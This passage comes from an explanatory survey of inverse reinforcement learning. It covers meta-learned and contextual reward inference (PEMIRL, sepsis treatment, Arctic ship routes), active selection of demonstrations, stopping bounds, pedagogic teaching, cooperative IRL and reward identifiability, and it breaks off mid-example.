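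They tested it in simulated houses, where a robot had to walk to an object or carry one to another place. With five demonstrations of each new task, replacing random starting weights with the learned starting point raised the success rate from 42.4% to 52.3% for carrying and from 87.9% to 90.7% for walking. (The paper's overall rates are 65.4% with random weights and 77.3% with the learned starting point, but the weighting of the two tasks that gives 65.4% would make the second figure about 72%.) Ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward function to all the earlier tasks, did worse than random weights, at 37.3% for carrying and 83.7% for walking. So the earlier demonstrations helped only when training prepared the network to adapt. In a separate navigation game, learning from scratch caught up with the learned starting point once there were 20 demonstrations.

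### Contexts that the learner can see

Sometimes the context is on record. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, take the example of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient's age and height stay the same throughout treatment and can affect which blood pressure a doctor should aim for. The learner sees these facts, so it has no context to infer. It has to learn how contexts determine rewards, and in the simplest version the relation is linear:

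R(s) = c · W φ(s)

Here c is a list of numbers describing the context, φ(s) lists the features of the state, and W is a table of weights. In the warehouse, c could be (1, 0) for a caution zone and (0, 1) for normal operation, so each row of W holds the weights for one context. A damp floor might be (0.5, 0.5). With the points used earlier, the expected slip damage would be 1, halfway between 2 and 0, and both routes would be worth 1. The learner can calculate these values without a demonstration on a damp floor.

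Belogolovsky and colleagues find W by minimising how much the best policy for the estimated rewards would outscore the expert's, averaged over contexts. With a linear mapping this problem is convex, and one demonstration per context is enough to learn from, because each provides evidence about the same W.

The method was tested in a simulator built from hospital records. The learned policies achieved almost the best possible value for new patients, although their actions often differed from the expert's. Behavioural cloning, with the patient's context as an input, matched nearly all the expert's actions for patients in its training data, but did poorly on new patients until it had much more data. The IRL method was given an exact model of how the simulated patients would respond to treatment. The cloning method received a compressed description of the same information, so the comparison was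 reasonably fair, but a real hospital would have to estimate such a model.

Ordinary IRL can also use a visible context by treating it as part of the state. In a small grid world, this approach took longer as the number of contexts grew, while the new method's time per step stayed the same.

A learner that can see the context has a large advantage because it can choose a treatment for a new patient without first needing a demonstration from that patient, while a learner that must infer the context needs at least one. But the mapping takes the relevant facts as input, so it can't be used if nobody recorded them.

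### A hidden context variable: PEMIRL

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder case, in which the learner has demonstrations from different tasks and no record of which task each came from. Its method, PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), gives each demonstration a context variable m, a short list of numbers. In a navigation task, m might come to represent the position of the goal, although nobody tells the program to use it that way.

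PEMIRL trains three neural networks together. The inference network q(m | τ) maps a trajectory τ to a probability distribution over the context m. The reward network f(s, a, m) scores action a in state s, given m. The policy π(a | s, m) chooses an action based on the state and context.

The reward and the policy learn by competing, in an approach called adversarial IRL (AIRL). The policy produces trajectories, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert instead of the policy:

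D(s, a, m) = exp f(s, a, m) / [exp f(s, a, m) + π(a | s, m)]

If exp f is 0.6 for an action that the policy takes with probability 0.2, then D is 0.75. The policy learns to take such actions more often, and the reward network learns to detect the remaining differences. Training them this way approximates maximum entropy IRL without summing over all possible trajectories.

Nothing described so far forces the system to use m. Suppose half the warehouse demonstrations come from caution zones and half from normal floors, and q returns the same m for all of them. The reward then can't depend on the context, so it fits the demonstrations best by making both routes equally attractive. The policy takes each route half the time, like the robot that chose by coin toss, and the discriminator cannot distinguish its trips from the operator's. Training can therefore meet its objective without the system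 learning that there are two contexts.

Yu and colleagues prevent this by adding a term for the mutual information between m and the trajectories that the reward leads to:

I(m; τ) = E[ log p(m | τ) − log p(m) ]

This is the average amount by which seeing a trajectory raises the log-probability of the context that produced it. For the coin-tossing robot it is 0, because the route is unrelated to m. With two equally likely contexts, its maximum is log 2, or 0.69, reached when the trajectory always identifies the context. For a noisily rational operator who takes the better route 88% of the time, it is 0.33 for one trip.

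The exact posterior p(m | τ) is too hard to compute, so PEMIRL uses q in its place. It also treats the average of log p(m) as a constant and drops it. What remains is E[log q(m | τ)], which is high when q can recover the context behind a generated trajectory. Each round of training then has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrations and use q to infer an m for each.
2. Have the policy generate trajectories, keeping one of these values of m fixed throughout each.
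3. Adjust q to give a higher probability to the m behind each generated trajectory.
4. Adjust f so that different values of m lead to trajectories that are easier to tell apart.
5. Adjust f again so that the discriminator better separates demonstrations from generated trajectories.
6. Adjust the policy so that the discriminator more often mistakes its trajectories for the expert's.

After training, q maps a single demonstration of a new task to a value of m. The reward function for the new task is f with this value of m, and a robot can train a fresh policy on it.

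This replaces the separate planning problem for each hypothesis with one pass through a network. It also avoids having to write down a prior over contexts, because step 1 takes its contexts from real demonstrations. The mix of demonstrations acts as the prior instead, so if hardly any of them came from caution zones, training does little to make q represent caution zones well.

### One demonstration of a new task

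The experiments used four simulated tasks. In Point-Maze, a point must get around a barrier to reach a goal. In Ant, a four-legged robot walks forwards or backwards. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a target, and in Sawyer Pusher, another arm pushes a mug to a target. Each method saw one demonstration before performing the task. The table gives the average return over five runs, where higher is better.

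| Method | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| Random policy | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |
| AIRL, no context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Imitation with context | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Adversarial imitation with context | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |

The context variable made a large difference, because AIRL without it had to learn one average reward for conflicting goals. But the two imitation methods, which use the same inference network but recover no usable reward, did about as well as PEMIRL on most tasks, so there was little reason to infer a reward for repeating a task in an unchanged environment.

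PEMIRL's learned reward helped when the environment changed. Yu and colleagues moved the barrier in the maze to the other side after the demonstration, so that copying the demonstrated path led into it. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while every other method scored about −29. They also disabled two of the ant's legs, so that it had to walk differently. The policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, against 331 for the expert, and the other methods all scored below zero. These results are good evidence that one demonstration had conveyed the goal and not just the movements, and they support the argument that rewards carry over to new environments better than policies.

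Part of the credit probably belongs to how PEMIRL builds the reward, an idea it takes from earlier work on AIRL. The reward network has two parts:

f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)

The h terms from successive steps of a trajectory largely cancel, so h can absorb whatever was useful for getting around in the training environment, leaving r to represent the goal.

Removing the mutual information term lowered the return from −14.1 to −39.2 in the maze with the moved barrier. (PEMIRL's return on this task is −9.0 in the main results, so the two sets of runs evidently differed.) The number of dimensions in m mattered less, and PEMIRL beat the other methods with one, three or five.

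The Ant test has only two tasks, so its "new" task is one the system was already trained on. The other three tests used 30 test tasks, which differed from the 100 training tasks only in where the objects or goals were. A more important limitation is that the researchers built a hidden context into every task, so the tests show that PEMIRL can find such a context but not whether real behaviour contains one. Because the tests measured only returns, they also don't show whether q's probabilities are accurate.

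*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations of agents, where the reward also depends on what the rest of the population does.

### A test on Arctic ships

In *Does Latent Context Help?* (August 2026), Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues tested this question on real data. They collected the radio position signals broadcast by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic from July to October of each year from 2016 to 2024, which gave 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels. Captains, owners and cargoes differ, so hidden priorities, such as tolerance for ice, plausibly differ from vessel to vessel.

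The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about seven kilometres wide. At each step, a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Twenty features describe its situation, including wind, waves, sea ice, the direction of the destination, and nine fixed facts about the vessel. They tested the models on 41 vessels that were not in the training data, and set aside three voyages by each vessel as demonstrations for inferring its context.

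The study compared three models: a linear reward shared by all vessels, a shared neural network reward trained by AIRL, and PEMIRL, which uses the same kind of network plus a context of eight numbers for each vessel. The second model is the important control because PEMIRL differs from the linear model in both its network and its context, and comparing only those two models cannot show which difference matters.

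| Model | Typical probability of the ship's actual next move | Length of planned route relative to the real one | New policy reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 15.7% | 0.77 | 17.5% |
| Neural network reward | 23.7% | 12 to 14 | 59.1% |
| Neural network reward with context | 19.8% | 12 to 14 | 59.2% |

The first column converts each model's average log-likelihood, with every vessel counting equally, back into a probability. The neural network's probability was 50.9% higher than the linear reward's, and adding the context then lowered it by 16.5%. (With every decision counting equally, the changes are +30.3% and about −12%.) Someone who compared only PEMIRL and the linear model would find a 26% improvement and might well credit it to the hidden context.

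Much of the neural network's gain came from avoiding very bad predictions. For the vessel that the linear model predicted worst, the linear model gave the actual moves a typical probability of under 1%, compared with 22% for the neural network.

The vessels behaved differently, and which vessel made a voyage accounted for about a third of the variation in measures such as speed and how often it turned. The context did not help because most of the difference was in speed, while the model chooses only directions, and because much of it came from the vessels' routes. On routes with at least three voyages, subtracting each route's average reduced the ratio of between-vessel to within-vessel variation in speed from 3.66 to 0.44. A ship that looks cautious may just be sailing where there is more ice, which the shared reward can already take into account.

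PEMIRL's reward depended on its context variable. Changing the context altered the reward about 60% as much as changing the state and action did. But the context largely duplicated information that the model already had, since a linear formula could predict the nine known facts about each vessel fairly well from the inferred context (R² = 0.63).

### Hiding the vessel's features

This suggested a fairer test for PEMIRL. If the shared reward no longer had information about the type of vessel, the context might make up for what was missing. The researchers recorded this hypothesis before the experiment, which guards against choosing a hypothesis to fit the result. They then removed all nine vessel features and retrained the models.

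PEMIRL still did worse. The typical probability of the actual next move was 20.9% with context and 25.1% without it. The shared neural network did slightly better than before, so the hidden features had apparently not been useful for choosing a direction. The test is therefore less decisive than it looks, because PEMIRL could not gain much by recovering them.

A further experiment in the paper's appendix raises a more serious doubt about the main result. The researchers generated artificial voyages by ships with two hidden styles, such as preferring northern or southern routes. PEMIRL still did worse than the shared reward at every strength of preference, even though the contexts certainly existed. Knowing the true styles would have improved the predictions only slightly, because a preference for north or south changes few individual moves. In a version with stronger directional habits, where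 knowing the style would have helped more, PEMIRL's inferred context distinguished the two styles no better than chance. These tests used one random seed and ten test vessels, but they mean that the main result cannot rule out hidden priorities among real captains, because this version of PEMIRL may have been unable to find them.

The results also depend on which version of the method is used. The original training objective was unstable on this problem, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues made several changes, including limits on how large some quantities could become. They also ran the original code, which predicted moves better than any of the three main models, with a typical probability of 27.6% per decision against 22.5% for the shared neural network. They attribute this to an extra term in the original objective that trains the policy to copy the expert's actions. Their explanation is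 plausible, because the original code scored close to plain behavioural cloning and its inferred contexts had collapsed to nearly the same value. But they report no version of the original code with only the context removed, which would have shown whether the explanation is right.

### Three measures, three rankings

The linear model was the worst at predicting moves but planned the most realistic routes. Its routes stayed within about 46 kilometres of the real ones, though in the examples shown they stopped short of the destination. The neural network rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. A model can predict most single moves correctly and still plan a very poor route for a voyage of hundreds of moves.

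For the third measure, the researchers froze each reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. With either neural network reward, the new policy reached its destination on about 59% of voyages, compared with 9% for random moves. With the linear reward, it reached 38.5% at one point in training, then fell to 17.5% because it learned to linger in high-reward cells instead of finishing the voyage, like the robot that stood on the detour collecting points. The design of the reward affected this measure, but the context did not. A version of AIRL that separates the goal from the shaping terms, as the original PEMIRL does, reached 81%.

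If the aim is only to predict the next move, it may be better not to infer a reward. A recurrent neural network that used the voyage so far as input gave the actual moves a typical probability of 44%. The last few hours of a voyage apparently helped predict a ship's next move more than three earlier voyages by the same ship.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues repeated the main comparison in the Gulf of St Lawrence, using ice-free voyages from 2024. The neural network improved predictions by 8.5%, and the context made them 12.8% worse. This agrees with the Arctic result, but the researchers trained each model only once on the Gulf data and had no weather data for the region. Both datasets also use the same coarse map and are limited to directions. Results could differ in a study of speed or one that grouped voyages by company or captain. They could also differ for drivers or doctors, whose choices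 may depend more on factors missing from the data.

The study's practical advice applies more widely than its result. Before adding a context variable, a researcher should check whether experts still differ when the visible circumstances are the same. If they do, the researcher should compare the model that includes the variable with an equally flexible model that doesn't.

### Splitting the reward into a general and a specific part

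PEMIRL has to practise in the environment of every earlier task, because its policy generates trajectories there during training. This is often impossible. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning a hundred homes without having access to those homes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, published in July, assume that the robot has plenty of recordings from related tasks and a few of the new task, and can practise only the new one. Instead of inferring a context variable, their method adds two rewards together:

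reward = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The general part, d, is a network that takes one demonstration and a separate state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert would take that action in the demonstrated task. It is trained on all the tasks, using actions from the same task as the demonstration as positive examples, and actions from other tasks or from the robot's own attempts as negative ones. The demonstration identifies the task for the network, so it serves as the context.

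The specific part uses p(s), which estimates how far a state is from anything the expert did in the new task. The method sets p to 0 at the demonstrated states and makes it as large as possible elsewhere, but lets it rise by at most a fixed amount per step away. This makes p roughly proportional to the number of steps needed to get back. With the paper's settings, where each step counts for 0.001 and λ is 100, a step towards the expert's path adds 0.1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 0.1. The robot therefore gains nothing overall by leaving the path and returning. This part guides the robot in states that no demonstration covers, where d alone may be uninformative.

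Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and locking doors. The positions of objects changed between attempts, and the robot had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each new task.

| Method | Average success rate over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Two-part reward | 81.2% |
| Behavioural cloning conditioned on a demonstration | 40.7% |
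| Adversarial imitation | 35.9% |
| AIRL trained on several tasks | 26.1% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |

The two-part reward did best on eight of the nine tasks. Both parts contributed, and without the recordings of other tasks, the method did little better than with p alone in most environments. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved results, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

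PEMIRL's 11.0% is weak evidence against learned contexts. Liu and Zhang gave every method a fixed amount of training, which PEMIRL had to divide among all the tasks while the other methods could use theirs on one. The other policies also started from behavioural cloning, which was not possible for PEMIRL's policy. The result does show that PEMIRL is a poor choice for teaching a robot a single task when training time is limited.

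Liu and Zhang warn that the finished two-part reward can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch, because its networks learn alongside the original policy and adapt to that policy's mistakes. If someone moved the barrier in the maze, the robot would need more practice while the reward kept learning, whereas PEMIRL's reward worked unchanged.

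## Choosing informative demonstrations and knowing when there are enough (2016 onward)

How many demonstrations a learner needs depends largely on which ones it gets. Suppose the warehouse floor really is a caution zone and β is 2. Slow trips, which have a probability of 0.88, then add 2 to the log-odds of a caution zone, and fast trips subtract 2. The average change per trip is

0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 = 1.5

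This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the operator's choices in a caution zone and in normal operation. Moving from even odds to 99% takes log 99, or 4.6 units, which is about three trips at the average of 1.5 units per trip. But each real trip adds or subtracts 2 units, so a learner that waits for 99% must see three more trips of one kind than of the other. This takes 3.9 trips on average, and the learner then picks the wrong context about once in 400 tries.

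The number of trips needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible contexts. With 100 equally likely contexts, if slow trips are just as strong evidence against each of the 99 wrong ones, reaching 99% takes 9.2 units, or about six average trips. A wrong context that closely resembles the true one increases the number of trips much more, and the learner can never rule out one that leads to identical behaviour.

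These counts are of forks, so if a recording has one fork in fifty steps, the learner may need to watch 150 steps to see three forks. The number needed also depends heavily on the operator's reliability. At a β of 0.5, an average choice at the fork adds only 0.12, and reaching 99% takes about 38 such choices.

### The cost of estimating a whole reward function

Without a list, the learner needs far more data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem of estimating every reward function compatible with an expert's behaviour. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as

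H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the error quadruples the requirement, and so, roughly, does doubling a large number of states.

The comparison with the two-route example is not quite fair, because this learner must also learn how the environment works. So must the learner in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which shows that on the order of n log n samples are needed for n states. Both results assume a perfect expert. If the learner already knew the environment, seeing a perfect expert act once in every state would be enough to determine the best policy, though not the reward function. Much of the data is therefore needed to learn the transitions and to find all the compatible rewards,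 and a robot with one job may not need to do either.

### Asking for the right demonstration

In active learning, the learner can also seek informative demonstrations by picking the state where the expert starts the next one. When the learner thinks a caution zone is as likely as not, the expert's choice at the fork provides 0.33 units of information on average. Once the learner's belief in the caution zone reaches 0.93, another choice at the same fork provides only 0.09, so asking about a different floor is probably more useful.

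Manuel Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL in 2009 with a rule under which the learner asks the expert about the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple case to show that this can waste questions. One action is worth either 5 or 7, and the only alternative is worth 1. The learner doesn't know exactly how often a noisily rational expert would take the better action, but the learner should take that action either way.

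Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking where the robot's current policy could do the most damage. Their rule, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior, and compute the best policy for the most probable one. This is the robot's current policy.
2. For each possible starting state, calculate how much value this policy would lose under each sampled reward function, compared with the best policy for that function.
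3. Sort the losses for each state and take the 95th percentile, which is called the value at risk.
4. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, then update the posterior.
5. Stop when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

In the warehouse, two slow trips leave a 7% chance that the floor is in normal operation, in which case the slow route loses 1 point. Since 7% is more than 5%, the value at risk is 1. A third slow trip reduces the chance to 1% and the value at risk to 0. The measure ignores the worst 5% of cases, so it would still be 0 if the loss in the remaining 1% were a thousand points. An average over the worst cases would include that loss.

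In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a grid has squares of several colours with unknown rewards. The robot's first question is the same under ActiveVaR and Lopes's rule. Under Lopes's rule, it then asks about a second square next to a blue one, although it cannot avoid blue from that side of the grid. Under ActiveVaR, it asks about a square next to a yellow one, where the answer could change the route.

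ActiveVaR also reduced the loss faster than Lopes's rule on random grids of 64 squares. On a grid with a barrier, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01, but the researchers had designed this kind of grid to have few informative states. In an earlier test where rewards were spread over many features, and the expert criticised the robot's attempts instead of demonstrating, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random. A rival method based on information gain did better per question in that test, but took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

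They also taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot considered 50 random layouts and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. Across 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller placement errors than random questions did.

### When the riskiest state is the wrong one to ask about

Value at risk has a weakness when the expert answers with only one action. A robot that starts in the aisle will reach the fork, so the aisle has the same value at risk as the fork. But if the learner asks about the aisle, the expert answers "go forward", which teaches the learner nothing. A whole demonstration from the aisle would avoid this problem because it would include the fork.

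But rules for requesting whole demonstrations can fail too. A 2023 rule adds up how unpredictable the expert's actions would be during a demonstration. In a grid containing a jail square with no exit, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert chooses among them completely at random. The rule therefore selected a demonstration from the jail every time, which provided no useful information.

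*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* avoids both problems by requesting demonstrations in the states where they are expected to reveal the most about the robot's own mistakes. It aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its loss is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as no policy meets this standard, there is a state where a demonstration provides at least a certain minimum of information. Since the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, the process must eventually end. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert.

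The guarantee is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, a β of 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ of 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 trillion questions. In a test on grids of 100 squares with the same β, ε and δ, a version of the method that gives more weight to states the robot visits often met the standard after about 50 questions. The weighting helped because the task had only two possible starting squares. The unweighted version did about as well as ActiveVaR. On smaller grids where the task could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods, so the choice of rule seems to matter most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

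All these rules depend on a good posterior, and this requirement has kept most tests small. Bajgar and colleagues chose up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each on random grids using QVIRL, which approximates the posterior with a distribution over Q-values. QVIRL did almost as well as the exact sampler ValueWalk. With AVRIL, whose posterior is overconfident, learning stalled after ten demonstrations.

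In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one expert trajectory and chose starting points for further ten-step demonstrations. Choosing by value at risk or by information about the reward gave substantially better results than choosing at random. But the 100 candidate starting points came from the expert's data, so the learner never had to find a useful situation itself. In a real cockpit or warehouse, someone would also have to put the expert in the requested situation, which may be expensive or unsafe.

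### Knowing when to stop

The losses that ActiveVaR uses to choose questions can also show when the learner has enough demonstrations. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum published the calculation in 2018 in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's loss under each and sort the losses from smallest to largest. With 1,000 samples, the 950th loss estimates the 95th percentile, but sampling error could make it too low. They therefore take the 961st, which is at least as large as the true percentile with 95% confidence.

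They tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 squares, using demonstrations of 100 steps, and compared it with a bound that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2008.

| Demonstrations | Bound from the posterior | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | not tested | 0.94 |

No policy could lose more than 10 in these grids, so the older bound was useless for small numbers of demonstrations. The new bound was above the true loss 98% of the time. The drop from 23,146 demonstrations to one comes partly from stronger assumptions. The new bound relies on the prior and the expert model, while the older one allows for every possible reward function, however improbable.

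A driving experiment shows the benefit of ignoring improbable reward functions. After one demonstration of safe driving, the posterior bound correctly ranked a safe policy first, one that ignored other cars second, and one that tried to hit them third. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy last because that policy preferred the right lane, unlike the demonstrator, and the difference in lanes was larger than the difference in collisions.

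The posterior bound fails if the learner assumes the expert is much more reliable than it is. When one action in five was random, the bound was reliable for values of β up to 10, but at 50 it was often below the true loss. The same problem occurs in the two-route example if the learner assumes a β of 2 but the operator's real β is 0.5. If the learner stops once one route leads by three trips, it assigns its answer a probability of 99.75% but is wrong 18% of the time.

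Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a practical stopping rule. They divide the loss by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 means perfect and 1 means no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is 95% confident that this figure is below a limit the user sets.

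They compared the posterior rule with two simpler ones in simulated grid and driving tasks. The first sets aside some demonstrations and stops when the robot's policy matches them all. The posterior rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations and was about as accurate. The second stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy. It needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the posterior rule but was much less accurate, because repetitive demonstrations can also leave the policy unchanged. Letting the robot choose the next state by value at risk reduced the number of demonstrated states by a further 13%.

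Eleven people then taught a simulated robot, with the limit set at 0.3. The table shows the share of states for which they had to demonstrate an action and their ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the final policy matched what they wanted.

| Stopping rule | Grid: states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
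| Policy has stopped changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Policy matches set-aside demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. A limit of 0.3 is lenient, since an accepted policy can lose 30% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. People's mistakes did not seem to be a serious problem, because about 14% of their actions in the grid were suboptimal, and in simulations the rule rarely stopped too early until that share reached about 20%.

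With the same limit, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from a simulated expert who acted in random states. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the people chose to demonstrate in more informative states.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Ho and colleagues had already found in 2016 that people act differently when they are teaching. Their model builds on an ordinary Bayesian observer, who sees a trajectory j and infers a reward function R on the assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A teacher anticipates this inference and prefers trajectories that lead the observer to the right answer:

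P(teacher shows j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest trajectories. At 0 the teacher picks at random.

In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first and the paved path is as short as the route across the grass. Someone who is only crossing the park takes the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. If the robot sees this person take the paved path, it should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden.

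Now suppose the grass is allowed and the person wants to teach this. Walking on the grass makes the observer certain of the right answer, while taking the pavement leaves the observer giving that answer a probability of only 1/3. The teacher takes the grass three times out of four when α is 1, and more than 99% of the time when α is 5.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Half were paid for reaching the goal, and the other half, the teachers, were paid according to how well a partner who watched them could find it. Reaching the goal would have shown the partner where it was, but the teachers more often chose routes that made it obvious earlier. For two of the goals, they took such a route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

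The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Teachers visited a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for participants who were not teaching. A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the rewards better from the teachers' trajectories than from the others'. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so teachers could take detours without losing points. Teachers in a real warehouse, where detours take time, would probably take fewer.

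Programs can also learn to demonstrate in this way. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), simulated teachers arranged coloured blocks. Some of them trained by trying to infer their own goals from their own demonstrations. These teachers succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for teachers that had learned only to reach the goals. When a demonstration could fit two goals, these teachers gave an ambiguous one 9% of the time, while the others did so 64% of the time.

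Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that identifies a reward function as precisely as behaviour allows. They showed that this reduces to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Good approximate methods exist for set cover. The result also gives a lower limit on the number of questions any active learner needs, since a learner cannot choose better than a teacher who already knows the reward function.

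### Teaching as a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a reason why a person who wants a robot to do well should teach it. In its model, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot helps satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it sees someone making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee.

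In their main example, each player acts once. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00 in total, a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

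Ordinary IRL is the robot's best strategy if the person acts like an expert working alone. But the person can generally do better by acting differently, even if the robot expects otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the simulated teacher visited several good areas. The robot used maximum entropy IRL in both cases and lost significantly less value after watching the teacher. However, the teacher knew how the robot would learn, which a real person might not.

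### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot can draw stronger conclusions if it assumes that the person it is watching is teaching. In the park, if it assumes a teacher with an α of 5, seeing someone on the pavement makes it 99.6% sure that the grass is forbidden. But if the person was only walking home, it should be 67% sure, so it is far too confident. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching is 67% sure when it could have been almost certain.

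Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teacher, robot expects teaching ≥ teacher, robot doesn't ≥ ordinary expert, robot doesn't expect teaching ≥ ordinary expert, robot does

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible match for the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with an ordinary robot as an ordinary expert would. This assumption might fail for a person who tries to teach but does it badly.

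They then tested both kinds of robot on the human data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worse with ordinary demonstrators than the ordinary robot did with teachers. But it also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the ordinary robot when people were trying to teach.

One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the ordinary robot's hardly changed. The mixture doesn't fully explain the result, since the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. A robot should therefore assume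 ordinary behaviour when it is unclear whether its operator is teaching.

When Milli and Dragan gave the robot a blend of the two models, it predicted the teachers' actions much better, but the robot's inferences about rewards did not improve. This can happen because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between a demonstration's probabilities under different reward functions, and a model can estimate the probabilities more accurately while still getting those ratios wrong.

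## What demonstrations cannot settle (2018 onward)

A learner needs fewer demonstrations when they are well chosen, but some questions stay open however many it gets. Different reward functions can lead to identical behaviour, and more data won't help the learner tell them apart. The learner's model of the expert may also be wrong, or the true context may be missing from its list of possible contexts. In either case, more data can make the learner surer of a false answer.

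### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. The best-known obstacle is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and change the reward for each move from s to s′:

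R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state adds its potential to the reward, and leaving the state subtracts it. If the final state has a potential of 0, these changes cancel over the whole trip, except for the starting state's potential. That potential is the same whichever action the expert takes, so the expert's choices don't change.

In the warehouse, take an ordinary floor, ignore discounting, and let the detour have a potential of 4 and every other state 0:

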